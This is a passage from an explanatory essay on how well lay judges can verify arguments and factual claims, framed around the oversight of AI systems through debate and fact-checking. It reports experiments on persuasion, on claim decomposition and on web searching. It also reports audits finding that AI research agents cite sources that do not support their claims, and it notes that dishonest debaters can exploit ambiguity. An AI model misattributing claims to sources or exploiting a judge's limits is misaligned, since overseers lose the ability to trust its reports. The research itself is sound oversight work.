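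The same task can also contain questions from both ends of the scale. In one of Laughlin's experiments, a group tries to discover a secret rule about playing cards. Suppose the four of diamonds fits the rule and the four of spades doesn't. Anyone can see that the rule isn't "fours". But "diamonds" and "red cards" both remain possible, and the cards seen so far don't show which to try next, so groups tend to choose the rule with the most supporters. With many explanations, a lay judge can likewise recognise a wrong one more easily than a right one.

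Groups can also miss an answer even when their members together hold all the necessary facts. Levine and Smith describe experiments in which a group chooses between two job candidates. The facts favour the first candidate overall, but each fact in that candidate's favour is known to only one member, while everybody knows the facts in favour of the second. Groups often discuss what everyone already knows and pick the weaker candidate. This happens less often when the experimenter presents the task as having a demonstrably correct answer.

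### One printed argument

*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested whether an argument can persuade people without help from the speaker's manner or reputation. In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three short puzzles, including the bat and ball, and justified their answers. After each puzzle, they read one printed argument from an earlier participant and could then change their answer.

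One argument for 5 cents was that prices of 5 cents and $1.05 differ by a dollar and add up to $1.10, which are the two facts given in the puzzle. One argument for 10 cents was that subtracting the $1 bat from the $1.10 total leaves 10 cents, but this involves no comparison of the two prices.

In 40 cases, a student had a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one. The student switched to the right answer in 18 of them (45%). In the 35 cases in which a student had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one, nobody switched.

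A follow-up with online participants used a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. If she is, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people say that one can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave that wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed it after reading an argument like the one above, and 62 of those could then justify the new answer correctly. All 19 people who had solved the puzzle kept their answer.

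To test whether people accepted the argument merely because it sounded clever, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. The correct answer is then "cannot be determined", and the argument for "yes" is invalid. Among people who had answered "cannot be determined", 21 of 50 accepted the argument when it was valid, but only one of 26 did when it was invalid. The wording of the argument was the same, so people must have been responding to its logic.

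This is good evidence that lay people can check an argument, but two features of the design make it less reassuring for oversight. The students who never switched had already recognised that the tempting answer was wrong, so an argument for it contained nothing new to them. Their record doesn't show how often a judge who hasn't solved the puzzle would accept a bad argument. Also, the people who argued for the wrong answer believed it, so none of them was trying to find the most persuasive case for an answer they knew to be false.

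### When the confident person is wrong

In conversation, people hear how sure a speaker is as well as what the speaker argues. Koriat (2015) cites studies in which the more confident members of a group had more influence on its decision. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, found this even for easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that person's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. These numbers are small, and they overstate the influence of confidence if the other partner was sometimes wrong too.

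Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, found that people who were the only ones with the right answer tended not to speak up if they were unsure of it, so a group may never hear the argument for that answer. They also note that few studies have observed groups directly, which limits what researchers know about how often people with the right answer demonstrate it.

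Trouche and colleagues think that some earlier experiments underestimated the effect of arguments because they used multiple-choice questions, where someone can pick the right option by luck and have no argument to offer. In their own group experiment, they counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it. Swiss students first tried the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick alone and then discussed it in groups. In all 11 groups where someone had solved it alone, the whole group adopted the right answer, even though someone else was the most confident member in four of them. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%.

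They had excluded one more group, in which a member had solved the puzzle but the group settled on a different answer. Its members followed the logic but disagreed about the wording, objecting that a widower or someone in a civil union might be neither "married" nor "not married".

Trouche and colleagues gave French ten-year-olds another puzzle, which shows how a correct argument can fail to persuade. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The collector pays €140 and receives €160, so the gain is €20. Many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than its last selling price seems to cancel the first gain. When at least one child in a group had the right answer, the group adopted it in only 8 of 13 cases, compared with 14 of 15 for two other puzzles. The children who were right could add up the payments but perhaps couldn't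 explain what was wrong with the tempting answer, so a judge may need a rebuttal of the wrong answer as well as a proof of the right one.

A confident AI system can be much more persuasive than the printed arguments in Paris. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people similar puzzles and let two-thirds of them consult a chatbot. On randomly chosen puzzles, the chatbot confidently gave the tempting wrong answer with a short explanation. People who consulted it on those puzzles followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

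| Condition | Share of puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The experimenters randomised who had the chatbot and when it was wrong, so the drop of 14 percentage points means that bad advice kept people from right answers they would otherwise have found. Nobody in the Paris experiment gave up a right answer. Timing may explain much of the difference. The Paris students had committed to an answer before they read the argument, whereas people with a chatbot could ask it before thinking about the puzzle. The chatbot users may also have trusted it more than they would have trusted an unknown student.

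In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. An oversight protocol usually can't include such feedback, because nobody knows the right answer yet. Its designers could ask judges to record their own verdict before they see any argument, although neither team directly compared this with recording a verdict afterwards.

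### What a novice lacks

These puzzles require only knowledge the participants already have. When an argument requires more, a judge can read it carefully and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had taken one mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates mostly sorted by surface features, such as ramps. The doctoral students sorted by the principle needed to solve each problem, such as the conservation of energy, so a ramp problem could end up beside one about a spring. A novice who reads a worked solution may follow every line of algebra without noticing that it starts from the wrong principle.

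Discussion can make answers worse when nobody has the necessary concept. Trouche and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which 13-year-olds had to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed. All points on a spinning record complete a turn in the same time, but those near the edge travel faster. The children gave more wrong answers after talking to each other. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the arguments for the wrong answer may have been sensible, given what the children knew. If so, the children judged the arguments competently and still reached the wrong answer.

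This is a problem for the original idea of demonstrability, which assumes that listeners know enough. Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams* that the idea fits poorly when team members differ in expertise and work on complex, multi-part tasks. They revise the conditions for such teams and provide a way to measure them.

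Web access doesn't make up for missing training either, at least on very hard questions. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this with *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Random guessing would have given 25%.

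The non-experts saw the right answer every time but usually failed to recognise it. Most specialist questions are probably easier, because Rein and colleagues wanted questions on which non-experts would fail and paid the writers bonuses for them. The non-experts also had nobody to explain the options to them. Their scores show how little it helps to see a right answer without an argument for it, as with the people who had to consider $5 for the ball. Experiments with AI debates try to measure how much a good explanation would add, which these scores don't show.

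A simpler explanation isn't always better, because the easiness effect makes readers surer of their judgement without giving them the knowledge they lack. Judges also can't rely on how sure they feel. Among people who gave the usual wrong answer to the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick, the most common confidence rating was the highest on the scale. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77% among people with access to the chatbot and 65% among those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

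### Judging arguments or deferring to experts

Hugo Mercier, one of the three researchers behind the Paris experiment, is optimistic about lay judges. He and Dan Sperber have argued that people reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate what others tell them. On this view, people who reason badly alone may still judge other people's arguments well. The experiments support this for puzzles. Among people with the wrong answer about Paul, Linda and Patrick, the more confident half were about as likely to accept the correct argument (42%) as the less confident half (36%), so a strong belief didn't stop them from recognising a good argument against it.

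The philosopher John Hardwig reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that an expert's evidence is often too extensive, and too hard to understand, for a lay person to assess. Someone who insists on judging it anyway will usually end up with worse beliefs than someone who trusts the expert, so it is rational to defer. Scientists must defer too, as in Hardwig's example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced all of its evidence alone. Levy similarly thinks lay people have little hope of settling expert disputes on their merits.

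In much of this dispute, the two sides are discussing different kinds of claim. The argument for a 5-cent ball contains everything a judge needs, while a reader of the physics paper has to trust the people who ran the equipment, however clear its reasoning is. Trouche and colleagues accept that discussion may not help when nobody in a group has the necessary concepts, and Hardwig's argument gives no reason to trust an expert about a sum one can do oneself. The two views conflict over claims in between, where a lay judge can follow an explanation but can't easily tell whether it leaves something out. Hardwig's position seems the safer starting point for these claims, because the experiments in Mercier's favour used arguments with nothing left out.

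One can test whether a judge who has accepted an answer also understands it. After the group discussions, Trouche and colleagues gave each student two new problems. One had the same structure as the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick. The right answer to the other was "cannot be determined", so a student who had only learned to say "yes" would get it wrong. Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 solved both. Some of the other 24 may have made a mistake on a new problem, but others had probably gone along with an answer they couldn't have defended.

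## Claims that depend on wording and context

Although the puzzles in those experiments had fixed wording, one group rejected the right answer because its members disagreed about who counts as unmarried. Speeches, news reports and AI answers are usually much less precise. A check can fail before the judge reads any evidence, because the judge doesn't know which claim to check.

### Wording that fits more than one claim

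Judges may disagree about a claim when the name in it fits several people. In *VERISCORE*, which presents a method for scoring the accuracy of long AI answers, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had three annotators compare claims with search results. One claim was that a certain woman was born in São Paulo. The search results included two women with that name, one from Venezuela and one from São Paulo, and each annotator gave a different verdict.

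Grammar can also make a claim ambiguous. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that credits AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. The sentence could mean that both companies made both advances or that each made one. If the surrounding text mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B saves water on farms, most readers will choose the second reading. If it only calls both companies environmental pioneers, readers can't tell which reading is correct.

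Often a claim is hard to check because it doesn't specify a place or a date. The claim that the legal drinking age is 18, for example, is true in the UK but false in the US. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, turned search-engine questions into about 11,000 claims and asked people to compare them with sections of Wikipedia articles. For 15% of the claims, one section supported the claim and another refuted it because the answer varied with the place or time, so anyone who stopped at the first relevant section could have reached either verdict.

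Claims with vague quantity words are harder to make checkable. If a resident claims that injuries "fell sharply on many roads", two judges can read the same table and disagree over whether an 18% drop is sharp and whether 12 roads are many. Further searching won't settle this, since the judges already agree on the numbers. Somebody has to replace the words with figures, and the resident may not have had any in mind.

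*The Case for Claim Difficulty Assessment in Automatic Fact Checking* (2021) notes that ambiguity can interfere with the search for evidence and can undermine the verdict even when the search goes perfectly. It adds that the builders of one early research dataset left out ambiguous claims to avoid this problem. Accuracy measured on such a dataset probably overstates how well the same judges or software would handle ordinary speech.

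Judges also may not look at context that is available to them. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Majer and Šnajder, 2024) describes a project in which annotators labelled statements from US presidential debates. The annotators could press a button to see the four preceding statements, and did so in 14% of cases. They were deciding which statements deserved a fact-check, not whether the statements were true, so judges who have to give a verdict might look more often.

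### Making a claim self-contained

A *self-contained claim* is one that a judge can understand and assess without the text it came from. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, set two conditions for rewriting a sentence to make it self-contained. A reader must be able to interpret the new sentence by itself, and it must be true in exactly the circumstances in which the original was true in its context. Krueger, in *How to Fact-Check Politics and the Media*, similarly advises journalists to make a statement as short as possible without losing context.

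Metropolitansky and Larson built an AI system, Claimify, that selects the checkable parts of a passage, resolves ambiguities and then splits the result into claims. With a separate step for adding context, the resident's sentence from the council meeting ("The city's report says the lower speed limit cut injuries by 18%, so it should be extended") would go through roughly these stages:

1. **Select.** Keep the parts that evidence could show to be true or false. The recommendation needs separate treatment.
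2. **Resolve references.** Name the report, the city and the limit. "Extended" could mean to more streets or for another year, and only the rest of the speech can settle that.
3. **Split.** Separate what the report states, whether injuries fell by 18%, and whether the lower limit caused the fall.
4. **Add the least context needed.** "Injuries fell by 18%" becomes "Recorded road injuries in the city fell by 18%, from 400 in the year before the lower limit to 328 in the year after."

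Claimify resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It also puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a judge can see which words the software added. A person who rewrites claims for others to judge could do the same.

In Choi and colleagues' main sample from Wikipedia, about 30% of sentences could stand alone, 60% needed edits to do so, and 10% could not be fixed with simple edits, often because they belonged to a longer story. The sample was also relatively easy. News and literary text were substantially harder in a pilot study, and the researchers excluded plot summaries from the main sample.

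People don't fully agree on when a sentence can be rewritten to stand alone. The paid annotators agreed 85% of the time, but because most sentences could be rewritten this way, much of that agreement would be expected by chance, and kappa was only 0.30. The researchers' own kappa was 0.51. When they reviewed 100 of the annotators' rewrites, they found the content sufficient and correct in 89%.

The right amount of context is also hard to judge. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) discuss a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. The name alone isn't enough, because a checker may match the claim with a different Ann Jansson. Adding "the Swedish footballer" solves this. Adding her birth date and club as well would make the claim harder to confirm, because a page about her may not mention either. Gunjal and Durrett therefore prefer the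 unambiguous wording that the most documents would fully support.

One test used 726 claims from AI-written biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. An AI checker judged about 68.7% of the claims correctly when they were split into short statements without added context, and about 74.7% after they were rewritten to include it. False acceptances improved more, falling from 78% of the unsupported claims to 61%. That is still very high, but these biographies were chosen because the names were confusing.

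### Cutting too small, or adding too much

Splitting has no natural end. Metropolitansky and Larson start with the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It divides neatly into one claim for each state, but one can go on to "California has implemented a ban" and finally "California exists". Song and colleagues found that an earlier system had turned a single statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims:

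- It is a place.
- It is a Napoleonic museum.
- It is one of the best Napoleonic museums.
- It is one of the best in the world.

If each counts equally, the first two can raise the score of an answer whose main boast is false.

Splitting a claim can also remove the part that matters most. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A judge can easily confirm that Congress impeached Johnson, but this doesn't show that his impeachment set any precedent.

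Adding too much context can also make a claim harder to check. Suppose a claim that an album came out in 2018 is rewritten to say that a compilation album came out in 2018. If the judge's source gives the year but doesn't say the album is a compilation, the judge can't confirm the whole claim, even though the year is right. In an experiment with artificial evidence, Gunjal and Durrett found that unnecessary additions of this kind caused problems for between 1.7% and 9.6% of claims, depending on the rewriting method. Even a low rate can matter because a long answer may contain dozens of claims.

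A reader can't always tell from a claim alone whether it has enough context. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete. But if Smith was speaking on a podcast about electric vehicles, a checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI and wrongly call the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson contrast this with a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped to secure George W. Bush's presidency. That claim looks incomplete, but only one court fits the description.

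They therefore propose testing whether missing context changes the verdict. The tester writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, gathers evidence for each version separately, and compares the verdicts. If they differ, the missing context mattered. Matching verdicts can still be misleading, so the tester also has to compare the evidence. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" may be judged true on evidence about a John Miller who designs buildings, when the original sentence was about Stephen Miller and Donald Trump's immigration policies.

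### Agreement about smaller claims

Despite these risks, raters tend to agree more when they judge small pieces. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of judging whether a long summary is faithful to its source. Raters either gave the whole summary one score or gave each clause a yes-or-no verdict, which the researchers averaged. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between raters (the standard deviation) fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of science fiction stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical articles.

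Some of this improvement probably comes from averaging many verdicts, which smooths out individual mistakes. The raters were also experienced freelancers, many with backgrounds in editing or research, so lay judges might gain less. Krishna and colleagues also measured accuracy in a smaller test, in which they changed a name or reversed the meaning in 50 of 100 clauses. Raters who had the source document classified 93% of the clauses correctly. These errors contradicted the source, but a summary can also leave out the ending of the story, which a clause-by-clause check cannot reveal.

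A summary's score also depends on how its clauses are weighted. Krishna and colleagues counted every clause equally, so a summary with 29 faithful clauses and one disastrous error would score 97%. They acknowledged that some clauses matter more than others but found no general rule for deciding which.

Even short claims leave room for disagreement. Song and colleagues' three annotators all gave the same verdict on 41 of 50 claims (82%), with a kappa of 0.73. The researchers traced the other nine to four sources:

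- **Mistakes.** One annotator accepted a claim about a writer on the strength of a page about somebody with a similar name.
- **Different readings of the claim or the evidence.** A claim stated that traits such as eye colour "can be chosen". One annotator objected that the source only described what parents could do in theory. The disputed birthplace also belongs here.
- **Long, complex claims.** One linked Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship to his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. Song and colleagues thought it would be hard to split further.
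- **Indirect evidence.** A claim stated that the disposal of radioactive waste aims to ensure public health. The source listed protection of the population from releases as a goal, and one annotator didn't treat this as support.

Nine cases are too few to show which source is most common. Better wording might have prevented some of the disputes over meaning, but it wouldn't stop an annotator from misreading a name. It may also help with the disagreements among professional fact-checkers over middling ratings, some of which arose because the fact-checkers focused on different aspects of a claim.

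The 82% also includes claims that couldn't be settled. The annotators unanimously called 15 of the 41 claims inconclusive, which leaves 26 of 50 that they unanimously judged to be supported or contradicted by the evidence. Some of the inconclusive claims were too general. For example, "Martha had passed away" doesn't specify which Martha.

### True statements that leave something out

A claim can be self-contained, precise and true, and still mislead. In the speed-limit example, suppose that the city recorded 322, 341, 316, 346 and 400 injuries in the five years before the change. The average is 345, and the fall to 328 in the following year depends on the starting point:

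| Starting point | Injuries per year | Fall to 328 |
|---|---|---|
| The year before the change | 400 | 72 ÷ 400 = 18% |
| Average of the five years before the change | 345 | 17 ÷ 345 = about 5% |
| The same average without the last year | 331 | 3 ÷ 331 = about 1% |

Every figure in the table is correct, so only someone who knows about the other years can object to the 18%. An opponent of the lower limit can mislead in the same way by mentioning only the 5%.

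Rewriting the claim doesn't remove this problem. The self-contained version already gives the figure of 400 and its year, but decontextualisation takes context from the surrounding text, so it can't add earlier years that the report never mentions. Metropolitansky and Larson's test has the same limit. "Injuries fell by more than 10%" is true if the starting figure is 400 and false if it is 345, but the tester would have to know about the 345 to write the fuller version. Naming the comparison year does at least let a careful judge question why it was chosen.

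A rewrite may also lose what a speaker implied. In an example from Choi and colleagues, someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup and is told that its best result was reaching the 2018 final, which implies "no". Under their definition, a rewrite must preserve the sentence's literal meaning but need not preserve this implication. The phrase "after the limit changed" can likewise imply a cause without stating one. In a debate, an opponent could point out the missing years or the unproved cause, but ambiguous words also make it easier for a dishonest debater to change position.

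### Suspected omissions in medical notes

*One note in three*, an August 2026 audit by Fox, Markham and colleagues, compared how often reviewers confirmed suspected omissions with how often they confirmed other suspected errors. It covered 565 medical notes that three commercial AI products had written from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and 5,898 suspicions passed its filter for importance. Two AI models then read each note with the full transcript and looked for a defensible reason to reject each suspicion. A third model decided when the two disagreed.

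| Suspected error | Suspicions | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Fact missing from the note | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

The reviewers were AI models, so these percentages don't measure what a patient or juror could confirm. The ranking still makes sense given what each check requires. A reviewer can confirm a wrong dose by comparing a number in the note with one in the transcript, but confirming an omission also requires deciding that the missing fact belonged in the note.

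The low rate for omissions could mean that omissions are hard to check or that the suspicions were weak. Fox and colleagues had an AI model examine 40 of the refused omissions. It attributed 17 refusals to the missing fact being unimportant and nine to that kind of note not requiring it. In ten cases the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Three refusals looked wrong, and in one case the transcript had never contained the supposed fact. A physician on the research team reviewed ten refusals, gave a verdict on eight, and agreed with the reviewers each time.

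This suggests that many of the suspicions were weak, mostly because the missing facts were minor rather than imagined. Among suspicions they rated highly important, the reviewers confirmed omissions about as often as errors of all kinds (15.3% and 15.7%), which supports the same conclusion. However, the same reviewers assigned the importance ratings, so they may have rated omissions as less important before deciding whether to confirm them.

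The rates also depend heavily on how strict the reviewers were. Fox and colleagues gave one of the models 1,295 of the suspicions again, this time asking it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It confirmed 79.0% of them, up from 9.3% under the strict instruction. Two clinicians separately saw 13 suspicions of various kinds that the reviewers had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine errors. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in those sessions, so they may have been inclined to accept whatever someone had flagged.

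The low rate for omissions therefore seems to come mainly from minor suspicions and a strict standard, and much less from trouble telling whether a fact was missing. A lay judge would probably struggle more with whether an omission matters. A patient can see that a note leaves out when a cough began, but may not know whether the next doctor needs that information. The AI reviewers also had a complete transcript to compare with each note, which lay judges often lack.

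## Evidence within reach and the trust placed in sources

When a lay judge has the full source, the easiest claims to check are those about what it contains, such as that the city's report gives a fall of 18%. One matching passage is enough to confirm such a claim, which is why some experiments on AI debate let the debaters show judges quotations that software has matched to the source. A claim that the report never mentions journey times takes longer to check, because the judge has to go through the whole report.

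A date alone can sometimes disprove a claim about who said something, for example if the quotation dates from before the supposed speaker's birth. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (Fan, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) drew on paid online workers, who listed the questions that professional fact-checkers had answered to reach a verdict. For quotations, many of the workers' questions were about when and where the person had spoken.

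### Finding the evidence and agreeing on it

A judge usually has to find the right passage without help. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents a collection of 87,026 claims on topics in Wikipedia. One annotator wrote each claim, and another searched Wikipedia for relevant sentences and table cells and decided whether they supported the claim, refuted it or left it open. When two or three people checked the same claim, their verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.65. When they had chosen identical evidence, agreement was 0.92, although the paper doesn't specify whether this figure is also a kappa.

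Aly and colleagues conclude that most disagreement came from the choice of evidence. In a third of the disagreements between two annotators, one had answered that there wasn't enough information, although only 5% of all claims ended up with that label. In the rest, the two gave opposite verdicts. Sometimes an annotator had failed to find the right page, for example because its title didn't appear in the claim. But others had miscounted cells in a long table, missed one false detail in a long claim, or made a careless mistake, so better access to evidence wouldn't have prevented every disagreement.

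The 0.92 figure probably also overstates how well people agree when someone else supplies the evidence. Annotators chose identical evidence for 42% of the claims, and these were probably the simpler ones. In TabFact, an older collection whose annotators received the correct table with each claim, agreement was 0.75. The FEVEROUS annotators were also better prepared than most lay judges, since only about half the candidates passed the trial rounds.

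Even with the right page open, a judge may have to decide what to conclude from something the page doesn't mention. One of the paper's examples is the claim that Shakira is Canadian. Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer and doesn't connect her with Canada. This doesn't strictly refute the claim, since some people have two nationalities. Aly and colleagues therefore told annotators to mark a claim as refuted if, given the evidence, they would feel misled by it. This rule is sensible, but it works only for judges who know what a page of that kind would normally mention.

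### Lay people who search the web

The web is much larger than Wikipedia and less reliable. Fan and colleagues asked online workers to check 500 claims that professionals had already judged, using a search engine that left out fact-checking sites. The workers averaged 8.8 minutes per claim, whereas professionals take between 15 minutes and a day. A smaller group of graduate student volunteers took about twice as long as the workers and were more accurate.

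Neither group could tell which claims were hard to check. Each person rated a claim's difficulty before submitting a verdict. They were equally accurate on claims they rated medium and hard, and only 4% more accurate on claims they rated easy. Their written explanations suggest why, since some cited no evidence and relied on a general impression, such as that something was impossible because the government couldn't enforce it. To check how many people had bought a product, a professional would confirm the year, find out how shops and online retailers count purchases, and break the total down by country, while a volunteer would probably accept one overall figure.

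Some workers also received a brief, a short list of background questions with answers, and this raised accuracy by 10%. About 45% of workers with a human-written brief gave their verdict without searching, even though accuracy was lower without a search.

Searching can also make people less accurate. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, report five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common answer served as the ground truth. In every experiment, searching made people more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true:

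| Comparison | Articles | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Two random groups, one encouraged to search | Less than 48 hours old | 5.7 percentage points |
| Same people before and after searching | Less than 48 hours old | 7.1 points |
| Same people before and after searching | The same articles, three to six months later | 6.6 points |
| Same people before and after searching | About COVID-19, less than 72 hours old | 6.7 points |
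| Two random groups, one required to search | Less than 72 hours old | 10.7 points |

The before-and-after comparisons had no group that rated an article twice without searching, so simply reconsidering may explain part of the change. The two experiments with random groups don't have this problem. In the first, searching raised the share of ratings that called a false article true from about 30% to about 36%. When people rated fresh articles before and after searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false".

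A likely explanation is the *data void*, a topic or phrase on which a search engine finds little reliable information. Publishers of false stories often copy one another and use phrases that nobody else uses. One article in the last experiment warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that contained both words, 63% returned an unreliable site, but none of those with "famine" and not "engineered" did. Searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten results 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. Leaving out the article itself lowered these figures to 57% and 18%. Only about 9% of searches used the headline or address, though, so most of the unreliable results must have come from other searches.

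People whose searches returned only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people chose their own search terms, and those who got bad results may have differed in other ways. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching raised belief in true articles from low-quality sources. Perhaps seeing almost any story repeated makes people more willing to believe it.

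In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched a misleading video and then searched online. After the search, their average rating of the video's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. They had doubted the video from the start, so they may have been looking for reasons to reject it.

The usual advice to readers is to open new tabs and look for confirmation or debunking instead of scrolling further down the page, as Nieman Lab explains in an article about Aslett's experiments. Their search terms probably matter a great deal. A search for the headline may return only copies of the story, while a search for whoever runs the website may show that the site has invented stories before. A lay judge can usually understand the results of the second search, which help in deciding whether to trust the source but don't show whether the story is true. The experiments tested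 the effect of searching, but not of training people to investigate sources, so they don't show how much such training would help.

### Whether citations in AI answers support the text

AI systems now do much of this searching for people. A *deep research agent* searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with links to its sources. A reader can rely on such a link only if the source contains what the agent attributes to it and is also correct. The city's report may give a fall of 18%, as the agent says, but that figure could be wrong because the police failed to record some of the injuries. A claim can also be true even though the linked page never mentions it.

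*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the links in reports by 14 AI models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. GPT-5.4's links all worked, yet the pages supported only 47.7% of its claims. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit of similar systems, found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%.

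Onweller and colleagues use "factual accuracy" to mean that the linked page supports the claim. An AI judge compared each claim with the page and gave no credit if the page didn't contain the fact, even if the fact was true. The researchers had reviewed between 50 and 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it. The method may be somewhat too strict, because when a link follows several sentences without links of their own, the software treats the link as the source for all of them. The models tested are no longer the newest, and their successors may do better.

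When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the links still worked and led to a page on the right topic, so a reader who only glanced at the linked pages would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

A model may also see too little of each source. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a small model received either 400 or 1,500 characters from each page. With the longer extracts, the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58%. When the researchers supplied the correct sources instead of letting the agent find them, the share rose from 37% to 58%.

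All these scores assume that somebody opens every link and reads the page, which many readers probably don't do. In the experiments by Roitero and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, many paid workers stopped at the first link or the brief, so unpaid, curious readers may well check less. Quoting the exact passage an answer relies on would make checking much easier, since the reader would only have to compare two short pieces of text.

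### Five kinds of evidence about rival experts

A judge who can't reach the evidence, or can't assess it, has to defer. This becomes difficult when experts disagree. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two of them:

| Kind of evidence | How a novice could use it |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Notice who answers the other's objections and who leaves them unanswered |
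| Agreement from other experts | Find out how many specialists take each side |
| Appraisals by other experts | Compare degrees, professional accreditation and experience |
| Interests and biases | Find out who pays each expert or gains from the conclusion |
| Track record | Look up earlier predictions whose outcome anyone can now see |

Counting experts is only useful if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a traffic engineer says that the lower speed limit caused the fall in injuries. Assume that such engineers say this 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The engineer's opinion is then four times as likely if the claim is true, and a judge who started at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second engineer agrees, the combined strength of the two opinions is:

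(first engineer's ratio) × (chance that the second agrees with the first if the claim is true ÷ chance that the second agrees with the first if it is false)

If the second engineer is equally reliable and worked from separate data, the second ratio is also 4, and the judge should move to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second engineer repeats the first one's opinion 90% of the time, whether or not it is true, the second ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and the judge should stay at 80%, even if a hundred more engineers do the same. The same is true of five websites that copy one story, and probably largely true of several copies of one AI model.

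But the second engineer doesn't have to start from nothing. Goldman points out that someone who looks for flaws in the first expert's reasons and finds none also adds some evidence. A small group of experts can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

A source's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to notice.

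Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. They are most convincing when an expert had to choose from many possible answers, such as thousands of medicines, because hardly anyone would guess right again and again. A novice can then place some trust in the people a proven expert trains or recommends. But a juror can't leave the court to look up a witness's past predictions, and Goldman accepts that novices will only occasionally know the records of both sides.

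### Whether these cues help

Levy agrees that all five kinds of evidence are relevant, but argues that in a lasting dispute a novice would need expertise to use them. A well-prepared speaker can beat a real expert in debate. Credentials don't settle much when both sides have them. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported campaigns to cast doubt on established science. Evidence of self-interest doesn't settle much either, since mainstream scientists also depend on grants and care about prestige.

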